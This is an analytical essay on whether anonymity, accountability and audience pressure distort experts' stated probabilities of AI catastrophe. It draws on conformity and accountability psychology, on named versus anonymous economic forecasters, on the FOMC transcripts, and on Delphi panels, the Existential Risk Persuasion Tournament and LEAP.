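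The other change was to have students write down their answer before seeing anyone else's. Errors fell to 1.4 behind the partitions and 1.7 face to face, although the students didn't sign the paper and threw it away afterwards. Students who wrote down an answer and then faced the group were much more independent than those who answered anonymously without writing anything down first.

Asch's conformity result has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated his experiment with 210 people on a Swiss campus and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Groups influenced opinions as well as factual judgments, with 38% of answers to Franzen and Mader's political questions following the group. They also review an older experiment by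 Richard Crutchfield in which participants answered anonymously. Of those under group pressure, 58% agreed that a threatened society may suspend free speech, compared with 19% of those judging alone.

Rewarding accuracy may not reduce conformity when the question is hard. In another experiment that Franzen and Mader review, a $20 prize for the best performers cut conformity to 15% on an easy task but raised it on a difficult one. The experiment had only 90 participants, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because someone who badly wants to be right and can't work out the answer has more reason to copy others.

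### When the audience's view is known

An expert speaking about AI often knows roughly what her listeners think and expects to have to defend what she says. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied this situation in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised a randomly chosen group that nobody could trace their answers. The rest signed their names and expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them learned that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some learned nothing about the person's views.

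Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion. On a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal), they averaged 4.80 when nobody could trace their answers, 5.48 when they expected a liberal audience and 4.36 when they expected a conservative one. If the two audiences wanted answers of 7 and 1, the weighted average r = (p + λa)/(1 + λ) gives a weight on approval, λ, of about 0.45 for the liberal audience and 0.13 for the conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues think the mostly liberal mood among their participants made people less willing to move to the right. By analogy, a researcher at an institute where most people are worried about AI might raise her stated probability of catastrophe for a worried visitor more readily than she would lower it for a sceptical one.

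People who didn't know the listener's views hardly changed their opinions, which averaged 4.68, but their thinking was more complex. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, giving 1 to a one-sided argument and 3 to one that recognised two sides. The average was 2.05 for people facing an unknown listener and 1.56 for people whose answers were untraceable. Anonymity may therefore make people more candid but less careful in their thinking, although even those facing an unknown listener weren't especially even-handed.

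The other half of participants gave their opinions straight away and wrote down their thoughts afterwards. They didn't shift towards the listener's view. It seems that people need time to imagine how a listener sees things before they adjust their opinions, though Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that they do so automatically. Adjusting for the thoughts people had listed reduced the first group's shift but didn't remove it, so some participants had partly persuaded themselves before they answered. If the same is true of probabilities, a researcher who prepares for an interview may move her answer further towards the interviewer's view than one who doesn't expect the question.

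Having to justify an opinion made people more one-sided once they had committed themselves, because they looked for reasons why they had been right. Those who had already answered and expected to justify themselves to an unknown listener scored 1.39 for complexity, compared with 1.64 for those whose answers could not be traced to them.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

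Public figures seldom meet these conditions when they talk about AI catastrophe. They can usually guess what the interviewer thinks, and someone who said 10% last year already has that estimate to defend. That person might respond to new evidence by improving the argument for 10% rather than changing the estimate.

Accountability can also affect which evidence a person uses. According to *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, people in the same company may favour different information depending on whom they answer to. In an advertising agency, research staff tend to favour the quantitative style of their supervisors, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Two employees of an AI company could likewise give different probabilities because one answers to engineers who want benchmark results and the other to a policy team that wants scenarios.

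### Answering for the result or for the reasoning

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people are judged on whether the forecast was right, from process accountability, where they are judged on whether the reasoning was good. Many have preferred process accountability, because people under pressure to get results may become anxious and stick to failing plans. But most of the experiments supporting this view lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers.

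In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested how accountability affects real probability forecasts. For ten months from August 2014, 1,850 volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned the volunteers to one of three kinds of evaluation. Outcome-accountable forecasters received only accuracy scores. Process-accountable forecasters received a score based on working habits, such as how often they updated their forecasts, and on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning. The remaining forecasters received both scores, weighted equally.

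The researchers averaged the forecasts within each condition and scored the averages with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2:

| Accountable for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

On a question with two possible answers, these scores correspond to a typical miss of about 37 percentage points for the outcome group and 41 for the process group. The difference is modest, and it grew over the ten months. But the process group's explanations did more to improve readers' accuracy.

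Unaccountable forecasters scored much worse (0.411) than a comparison group accountable for outcomes (0.282). Accountability may not explain the whole difference. Chang and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group. Those forecasters also received no feedback, which could explain much of the gap.

Nobody can hold a forecaster accountable for the outcome of a question about extinction, so process accountability is the only kind available. It ranked last of the three kinds in this tournament, but that is no reason to reject it for AI catastrophe, where the alternative is no accountability. The people who rated the written reasoning saw neither the forecaster's name nor the probability, so a forecaster couldn't earn a better rating by giving a number the raters liked. An AI researcher who must explain a 20% estimate to colleagues who can see the number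 doesn't have that protection.

### Coming to believe what one has told others

The effects described so far are mostly on what people report, but E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes showed in 1978 that adjusting a message to an audience can also change what the speaker remembers. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the experiment. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted kindly or unkindly. They learned that a listener liked or disliked him, then described him to the listener, who had to identify him from the description. Participants gave kinder descriptions when the listener liked him. Their later recall of the essay was biased in the same direction, even when they first tried to recall it two weeks later.

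This bias disappeared when participants expected to send a message but never wrote one, so knowing the listener's opinion wasn't enough to produce it. Psychologists call the bias the "saying-is-believing" effect.

Echterhoff and colleagues found that whether speakers' memories shift depends on their trust in the listener. Memories shifted after speakers heard that the listener had correctly identified the man, but not after they heard that the listener had failed. They also shifted for a listener from the speaker's own group, but not for an outsider. In later experiments, reported in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that German speakers' memories did follow a Turkish audience when three Turks shared the same opinion of the man. Agreement among the outsiders apparently made them more credible.

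Researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times, though often in small experiments by overlapping teams. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025) found it among 70 Chinese students, whether they typed their message or spoke face to face. The listener's attitude affected recall even more than it affected the messages. That is odd, because in the German experiments summarised in *Modelling the Effect of Audience Tuning on Generative Episodic Memory* (Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues, 2025), speakers leaned towards the audience's attitude more in the message than in later recall.

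A large replication across many laboratories would settle how big the saying-is-believing effect is, but none seems to have appeared. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory test of a related claim from cognitive-dissonance theory, that people who agree to argue against their own view come to believe their argument. The test did not support that claim. This doesn't refute saying-is-believing, which uses ambiguous material and a trusted listener, but it is a reason not to assume that any public statement changes its speaker's mind.

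If the effect extends to probabilities, the audience most likely to change a researcher's belief is one she trusts. Fayyaz and colleagues note that when people tune a message out of politeness or for a reward, their later recall is less biased. An executive who softens his language for reporters he regards as a nuisance may stay as frightened as before, but he might come to believe a softer version that he tells colleagues he respects. Pinelli et al. (2022) had speakers address several audiences with different opinions and found that the speakers' memories followed only the audience with whom they had formed a shared view. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, found that speakers' own impressions also shifted after they addressed many people at once, provided they trusted the audience and saw it as a unified group. A professional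 community fits that description better than a newspaper's readership does.

This would make the effect of an audience harder to measure. Suppose a researcher believes 30%, but when she talks to colleagues who favour 5%, she states the midpoint, 17.5%. Suppose a fifth of the shift in her statement carries over into her belief each time. After one talk she believes 27.5%. After ten she believes 13.7% and tells her colleagues 9.4%. An anonymous survey would then find a gap of only 4.4 percentage points between her private and public answers, down from 12.5 at the start. Most of the audience's effect would now be on her belief, which anonymity can't undo. The one-fifth is invented, and these experiments don't show that the effect accumulates.

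### Carrying the results over to AI catastrophe

The direction of these effects probably transfers to p(doom) estimates better than their size does. It would be surprising if people shifted their opinions on the death penalty towards those of a known listener but never did so with p(doom). The size may differ because people can't check the probability of an unprecedented event as they can the length of a line. Deutsch and Gerard's students made more errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.6 per series) than with the lines in view (2.2), which suggests that uncertainty makes people easier to influence.

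Deutsch and Gerard also proposed, but did not test, that people will stop treating others' answers as evidence if they think the others are just as unsure as they are. A researcher who believes that all her colleagues are guessing about extinction would then have little reason to learn from their estimates. But she would also have little confidence in her own estimate, so she would be less able to resist a wish to please them.

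Another difficulty is that the size of a change in probability depends on how it is measured. Moving from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds roughly a hundredfold, as does moving from 1% to 50%, but the first change is less than one percentage point and the second is 49. Experiments that measure opinions on a seven-point scale can't show whether social pressure shifts probabilities by a similar number of percentage points or by a similar factor in the odds. If it shifts everyone's answer by a similar number of points, a sceptic who believes 0.01% might say 1%, which multiplies her estimate by a hundred but barely changes a survey's average. If it shifts everyone's odds by a similar factor, the same pressure could turn a colleague's 1% into 50%, which would be easy to notice.

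Experts also differ from the students in how much they have already thought about the question. FOR 2812's *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a German research project's plan for further experiments, predicts that people who are confident in their own earlier judgment will show less memory bias after tuning a message to an audience. Someone who has spent years on AI risk may therefore be harder to sway, whether by other people or by her own tuned messages, than a machine-learning researcher who has no earlier judgment and first considers the probability of extinction when a colleague brings it up.

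## Named and anonymous forecasters in economics

Economic forecasters resemble AI researchers more closely than students judging the lengths of lines do. They have thought about their subject for years, they know roughly what their colleagues expect, and their careers depend partly on how their forecasts look. Some surveys publish forecasters' names beside their predictions, while others keep them anonymous. The outcome is usually known within a year or so, which lets economists check whether the forecasts were biased towards the consensus or away from it.

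### Boldness and experience

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, tested whether concern for reputation affects published forecasts. He used Business Week's year-end survey, in which named economists predicted the next year's economic growth, unemployment and consumer prices. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), his sample covered 118 economists and 15 econometric models from 1971 to 1992. He measured boldness as the gap between one person's forecast and the average of everyone else's. He argued that experience shouldn't affect this gap if forecasters cared only about accuracy. For economic growth, the gap widened by 0.22 percentage points with every ten years of experience, when growth itself was often only 2% or 3%. The bolder forecasts were generally less accurate.

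A few people account for much of this. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while boldness rose sharply among the 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names. These founders now had more to gain from being quoted, though they were no more identifiable than before, since Business Week had always named them. Another possible explanation is that economists start their own firms when they become surer of unusual views.

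Before Lamont's paper was published, Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated its test on an anonymous survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs this survey every quarter with around 40 forecasters and publishes their answers under code numbers, so researchers can follow one person for years without learning who it is. Stark's results contradicted Lamont's, but he thought a difference in the surveys' methods could reconcile them. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, since a bold forecast brings no publicity to someone whose name doesn't appear.

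That explanation looks weaker in light of *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which reports a similar test on another named panel, the Wall Street Journal's half-yearly survey. The newspaper publishes economists' forecasts with their names and employers. In the surveys from 1982 to 2002, someone with ten years on the panel was about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average interest-rate forecast than a newcomer. Mitchell and Pearce also cite a study of the Livingston survey, whose data don't identify respondents by name.

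| Survey | Names published | Bolder with experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Business Week | Yes | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal | Yes | No, slightly less bold |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | No |
| Livingston | No | No |

The two named panels disagree with each other, so naming forecasters can't fully explain why the Business Week panel differs from the anonymous surveys. Some of the disagreement may be a selection effect. Mitchell and Pearce suggest that people who made extreme and inaccurate forecasts may have left the Wall Street Journal panel to avoid bad publicity, which would make its long-standing members look more cautious.

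The evidence for an effect of owning a firm is stronger. On the Wall Street Journal panel, economists whose firms bore their names made interest-rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of other economists. This difference is several times the effect of ten years' experience. In a third survey, Blue Chip, independent forecasting firms also made more extreme forecasts of economic growth. The incentive to attract attention therefore seems to matter more than seniority.

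Employers may affect the direction of a forecast as well as its boldness. Mitchell and Pearce describe Takatoshi Ito's finding that economists in Japanese export industries leaned towards forecasting a weaker yen, and those in import businesses a stronger one. Both groups tended to forecast the outcome that would help their employers. Ito called this wishful thinking, and it could reflect sincere belief as easily as deliberate shading of the forecast.

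### Leaving the names out

The Philadelphia survey is anonymous partly to encourage candour. In a 1993 account quoted by Marinovic and colleagues, Dean Croushore says that anonymous forecasters are more likely to take extreme positions they believe in, because they feel no pressure to conform to the consensus. He also reported the worry that people who face no consequences for a poor forecast will take less care over it.

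Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in this anonymous survey than in the Business Economic Outlook, which names its forecasters. If naming forecasters mainly encouraged them to exaggerate, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together. The result fits Croushore's expectation, but carelessness or greater exaggeration in the anonymous survey could also explain it. Marinovic and colleagues suspect greater exaggeration. The two surveys also have different panels, so the comparison includes a selection effect.

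A better test compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and Nadia forecasts 3%. If she honestly thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below 3%, growth should exceed her number about half the time over many such forecasts. She is probably exaggerating her difference from the consensus if growth falls short of her number 65% of the time, and probably understating it if growth exceeds her number that often.

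Tests of this kind have found that forecasters exaggerate their differences in both anonymous and named surveys. Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, found exaggeration in the anonymous Philadelphia survey at every horizon except the shortest, where forecasters seemed to herd. That herding is doubtful, because Clements (2018), in *Do macroforecasters herd?*, showed that such tests can indicate herding when forecasters differ only through random noise. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann ran the same kind of test on the Wall Street Journal's named panel, using its forecasts of house prices and housing starts from 2006 to 2010, and found that these forecasters also moved away from the consensus.

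Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, attribute this to forecasters reusing their public forecasts, including the exaggeration, in anonymous surveys. People in the industry had described the same habit to Marinovic and colleagues. Gemmi and Valchev found support in a questionnaire that the European Central Bank sent to its anonymous panel. More than 90% of respondents in 2008, and more than 80% in 2013, said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one.

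Gemmi and Valchev also tested whether forecasters in the Philadelphia survey gave too little weight to information that everyone had. Suppose last quarter's average forecast for economic growth was one percentage point above a forecaster's own previous forecast. If she had made full use of that average, it wouldn't help predict her next error. But for a given revision to her forecast, growth tended to come in 0.57 points above her new number. The errors ran in the same direction for all 15 economic variables, as one would expect if forecasters wanted to stand out from the average.

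They then repeated the test on the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts, which the public sees only after five years. For 8 of 11 variables, they found no statistically significant sign of the same error. This is moderately good evidence that competition for attention causes the error, though the staff may just be better forecasters. The estimate for economic growth was 0.22, with a margin of error that included 0.57. Overconfidence could also produce the pattern in the Philadelphia survey, because people who overrate their own models will neglect what everyone else knows.

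Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' honest beliefs about economic growth were less than half as dispersed as the forecasts they reported. If their model is right, the distortion is large. But the survey was anonymous, so this estimate doesn't show how much forecasters would change their answers if their names appeared.

An anonymous survey of AI researchers may be a better benchmark for honesty than one of professional economists, who always have a recent forecast to copy. Most of the thousands of researchers who answer ESPAI have probably never published an AI catastrophe probability.

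### A committee discovers its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, allows a comparison of people in the same job before and after they lost their privacy. In 1993 its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings and that the public would be able to read them after a five-year delay. Members had always spoken in front of each other, so the new audience was outsiders and future readers.

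*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, compares what members said before and after this discovery. In their model, members who care about their careers may find it less risky to disagree in private than on the record. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Meade and Stasavage add in a summary for VoxEU that members had often interrupted each other and spoken without preparation, but later relied more on prepared statements.

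Formal votes changed too, although mainly for one group. The committee includes governors, who sit on the Federal Reserve's board in Washington, and the presidents of its regional banks. Calomiris (2020) gives counts of dissenting votes that allow a comparison of the two periods:

| | Dissents a year, 1957–1993 | Dissents a year, 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Regional bank presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

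Publishing the transcripts probably doesn't explain most of the drop in governors' dissents. The transcripts exposed both groups, but only the governors almost stopped dissenting, and the committee was already publishing its votes before 1993. Calomiris believes that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, the official record understates how much they disagree.

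In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2014, final version 2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat looked for two effects of being on the record. Members might prepare better because outsiders would read their words (discipline), or they might avoid saying anything that made them stand out (conformity). A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would also pick up changes in the economy and in how Greenspan ran the committee.

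To separate the effect of publicity from that of changes in the economy, Hansen and colleagues compared new members with experienced ones. Newcomers have less established reputations, so they should react more strongly to publicity, while a change in the economy should affect both groups. Suppose newcomers asked five fewer questions per meeting after 1993 and veterans asked two fewer. The researchers would attribute the extra three to newcomers' greater concern for their reputations. This method could not detect any effect of publicity that was equally strong in both groups.

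They distinguished discipline from conformity by comparing how members spoke in different parts of the meeting. To measure what each member talked about, they used an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. When members reviewed the state of the economy, newcomers covered more topics and referred more to data, which suggests better preparation. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, newcomers took less part and kept closer to Greenspan's topics, which suggests conformity.

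Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether topics a member raised appeared later in others' remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, so the gain from preparation seems to have outweighed the loss from conformity. Publicity may therefore make speakers less willing to disagree while making their reasoning more useful, an improvement that a measure based only on dissent would miss.

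Different incentives probably explain why committee members moved towards the chairman, whereas published forecasters tend to move away from the consensus. A forecasting firm's founder wants potential clients to remember her, while a committee member has to agree on one interest rate with colleagues she will meet again in a few weeks. On AI catastrophe, an AI company's employee is more like the committee member, and an independent commentator is more like the founder. Publishing names could therefore bring estimates closer together inside a company and spread them further apart among commentators.

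### Why catastrophe probabilities may behave differently

Economic forecasts are eventually compared with outcomes, so an economist who predicts 9% growth and gets 2% will look foolish. The Wall Street Journal has printed commentary on how its panel's last forecasts turned out. This doesn't guarantee that forecasters put accuracy first. Lamont told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters "get paid for" their reputation, and none of the 33 regular Wall Street Journal forecasters whom Mitchell and Pearce examined beat a simple prediction that long-term interest rates wouldn't change.

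A small calculation shows how much this restraint could matter. Suppose a forecaster whose honest forecast is h, and whose colleagues' average is c, publishes f to maximise

κ|f − c| − w(f − h)².

Here κ is the value she places on standing out, and w is how much she minds departing from her honest forecast, because of either her conscience or the risk of being wrong in public. If h is already above c, her best choice is

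f = h + κ/(2w).

If the risk of being wrong in public accounts for four-fifths of w (an invented figure), removing that risk makes the exaggeration five times as large, so an economist who would have exaggerated by 0.2 percentage points exaggerates by 1 point. When people forecast AI catastrophe, that risk is almost entirely absent, so it does little to restrain exaggeration.

Gemmi and Valchev estimate that exaggeration makes the average forecast of economic growth more accurate, cutting its mean squared error by about a third. Honest forecasters all rely on the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight. When each forecaster exaggerates her own evidence, the average gives the public information less weight, and many of the forecasters' separate errors cancel out.

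There is no reason to expect such cancellation in estimates of AI catastrophe. Suppose 100 researchers believe the probability is 5%, but 20 of them want attention, so ten say 0% and ten say 50%. The average answer rises from 5% to 9%, even though equal numbers exaggerated in each direction, because answers can go much further above 5% than below it. The median stays at 5%. Anyone who compares only the averages of named and anonymous answers could therefore mistake a general wish to stand out for a bias towards alarm.

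The economic evidence also mostly concerns forecasters' desire to look competent or get noticed. Few people think worse of an economist's character because she forecasts 3% growth instead of 2%, so we can learn little from these surveys about the moral disapproval that a very high or very low AI catastrophe probability can attract.

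## Expert panels that hide who said what

A Delphi panel lets experts respond to each other's arguments without knowing who made them, whereas surveys of economists usually collect each forecast separately. According to the University of Udine's *Delphi*, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, developed the method in the 1950s to forecast the damage from atomic bomb attacks. McKiernan's *Delphi technique* (2007) explains that RAND had soon run into the limits of probabilistic forecasting, which copes badly with technological upheavals.

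### One panel, round by round

A typical panel has 15 to 25 members, who fill in two to five questionnaires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk.

In September 2025, each expert answered alone online. For every risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought things might get within five years. They could also give written reasons. In October, the organisers showed them histograms of everyone's answers and the reasons, without names, and let them revise. In November, the experts got another round of feedback and a last chance to revise. The organisers then averaged the answers.

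Suppose one of these experts first put the probability of catastrophe at 2%. In October she sees that most of her colleagues gave estimates between 10% and 20%, and she reads an argument for 40%. She can't tell whether it came from a Nobel laureate or from the person who will review her next grant application, so she has to judge it by its content. None of her colleagues will know whether she moves to 8% or stays at 2%.

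The University of Guelph's *Delphi Technique* explains that organisers often hope a panel will converge on the best answer. The experts on Saeri and colleagues' panel still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds. Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, they gave dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Their average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of anything close to extinction.

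The panellists were anonymous to each other, but the organisers' software must have kept track of who gave which answers, because it filled in each person's earlier answers at the start of a new round. Many panellists are named as co-authors, and the acknowledgements name others and thank those who chose to remain anonymous. An expert who rated every risk at 1% could therefore be a co-author of a paper that calls for urgent action, and readers couldn't tell how she had answered.

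### Who learns what

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who developed the Delphi method at RAND, thought that people in meetings form opinions hastily, defend what they have already said and give in to persuasive colleagues. Saeri and colleagues chose Delphi partly to reduce conformity and deference to status.

OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that the facilitator has to pass on the important information because the experts never meet. The facilitator usually knows who gave each answer and can influence the discussion by choosing how to summarise it. Hiding experts' names from their colleagues therefore doesn't remove the sponsor effect.

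In the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts estimate privately, discuss the results openly and then estimate again in private. They know who is arguing for what, but the facilitator shows the estimates without names. A researcher can therefore say little in the discussion and still submit her real estimate.

In the Sheffield framework, experts meet in a workshop and first write down their estimates privately. The facilitator then shows the estimates to the group, and the experts discuss them until they can agree on a probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Anyone whose estimate is far from the others will probably have to explain it, which reveals whose it is.

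Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, doesn't require experts to agree. The organiser questions each expert separately and includes some questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Experts who do well on these get more weight in the final result. The report names the experts and may print their individual answers under code numbers, without showing which number belongs to which expert.

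| Protocol | What colleagues can learn | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Answers and reasons, without names | The combined result, and sometimes who took part |
| IDEA | Who made which argument, but not who gave which estimate | The combined result, and sometimes individual answers under codes |
| Sheffield | Who made which argument, and usually who gave which estimate | The distribution the group agreed on, and often who took part |
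| Cooke | Little about each other's answers before giving their own | Who took part, and individual answers under codes |

All four keep a researcher's estimate from the public. Only the Sheffield framework routinely shows it to colleagues, but the organisers can normally see it in all four.

### Whether hiding names improves the answers

Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining people's judgments. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

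If Delphi had no advantage and every study with a winner were a coin toss, it would have a less than 1% chance of beating averaging in at least 12 of 14 studies, and about an 11% chance of beating an ordinary meeting in at least five of six. The evidence that Delphi beats an ordinary meeting is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it beats averaging.

Anonymity can't explain why Delphi does better than averaging separate answers, because people who answer separately don't learn who said what either. The advantage probably comes from the feedback and the chance to revise. Delphi also does better than ordinary discussion groups, which aren't anonymous, but members of those groups also talk instead of writing and often have to agree on one answer. Any of these differences could explain why the groups do worse.

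Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. In one of these, the nominal group technique, people write down their ideas privately and then discuss them face to face. If it works about as well as Delphi, hiding names may matter less than structuring the discussion. But *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* points out that there are few validation studies, and that many omit relevant details of how they were run.

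A better test would give two panels the same questions, feedback and number of rounds, but show names beside the answers in only one. Nobody seems to have published such a test with experts estimating probabilities. The closest evidence is Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment, in which anonymity reduced conformity much less than having students write down an answer first. A Delphi panel both hides names and collects private first answers, and the private answers may do more to prevent conformity.

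Other experimenters have varied anonymity alone in groups that exchange ideas by computer. In 1990, Terry Connolly, Leonard Jessup and Joseph Valacich found that groups produced the most ideas and comments when members were anonymous and one of them, planted by the experimenters, was critical, but the ideas were no better on average. In 2000, Tom Postmes and Martin Lea reviewed 12 studies and found that the only reliable effect of anonymity was to increase the number of contributions, especially critical ones. Hiding names might therefore bring out more objections in a panel on AI catastrophe, but these studies give little reason to expect better estimates.

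### Nobody has to answer for a careless estimate

Panellists can answer carelessly without embarrassment if nobody knows which answers are theirs. Some forecasters seem to have done so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Another forecaster reportedly predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live, perhaps because they were thinking in billions.

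Careless answers, like strategic ones, can distort a small panel's average. In Saeri and colleagues' study, as few as 34 experts rated a risk, so one person who entered 100% instead of 10% could raise that risk's average by 2.6 percentage points.

Publishing names can discourage such answers, but it brings back the pressure the panel was meant to remove. If the organisers know who gave each answer, they can instead check answers privately for contradictions, ask for reasons and pay for good work, though each panellist then has to trust the organisers with her estimate.

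### The persuasion tournament

The tournament brought together "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) and specialists in various threats to humanity. They first made estimates alone, then discussed them in teams, with incentives to share their best arguments.

Much of the debate took place in written comment threads, where participants could reply at different times and didn't have to meet. The threads gave them less anonymity than a Delphi panel would have, because a Delphi panel presents each reason without attributing it to anyone. Someone who follows a thread for weeks can learn which arguments come from the same account, even if the account doesn't show a real name.

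The AI experts' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was roughly 2%. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If participants had badly wanted their teammates' approval, the two groups might have moved closer together. But superforecasters may care more about what other superforecasters think, and that pressure would keep the groups apart.

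The format may also have made persuasion difficult. Damien Laird, a participant, had never had a conversation in an asynchronous comment thread where both sides learned something and changed their beliefs. He kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements further. Calls might have helped, but they would also have made it easier to tell who held which view.

Dropouts make the lack of convergence harder to interpret. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views, or more willing to spend months on the project.

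The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by then. These shorter-term questions therefore haven't settled which group to believe, and giving more weight to the better forecasters, as Cooke's method does, would do little to resolve an eightfold disagreement about extinction.

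### LEAP

The institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for new forecasts roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP is confidential rather than anonymous, because the institute pays panellists and scores their accuracy.

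The paper names its authors and describes the panel by profession, employer and academic standing. It reports medians and percentiles for groups such as economists or industry staff, so these figures don't reveal what any one person said. Some descriptions narrow down who the panellists could be. For example, 12 of them are among the 173 people TIME magazine listed as the most influential in AI in 2023 and 2024.

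Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. They also explain their forecasts in writing, and human judges and language models award prizes for the best explanations. These prizes are useful for forecasts about 2100 because they can be paid straight away, while accuracy prizes can't encourage care on questions that far off. The institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that participants can't exploit them. It excluded only two experts, but 35 members of the public, for rushing through the surveys and writing almost nothing.

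For some questions, LEAP uses the panel's own future answers as the outcome. One asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Such questions let respondents express an awkward view as a prediction about colleagues, but also reward them for guessing what colleagues will say.

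Even with confidentiality, few people in the AI industry took part. Of the 1,640 people on LEAP's expanded industry list, 57 completed a survey (3.5%), compared with 96 of 881 policy professionals (10.9%). Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the group that LEAP wanted to represent but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. Those who didn't take part may have been too busy, found the pay unattractive, worried about their contracts or doubted that their answers would stay private.

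Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the employees who answered about twice as much weight, which hardly changed the results. But the correction assumes that these employees think like those who didn't answer. If the employees most frightened of AI were also the most afraid of exposure, LEAP would still miss them.

LEAP's newest catastrophe figures come from a survey that closed on 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period:

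| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either scenario. Asking about each scenario separately may also take some pressure off respondents, because an economist who thinks rapid progress is unrealistic can answer 10% for that scenario without appearing to predict a disaster.

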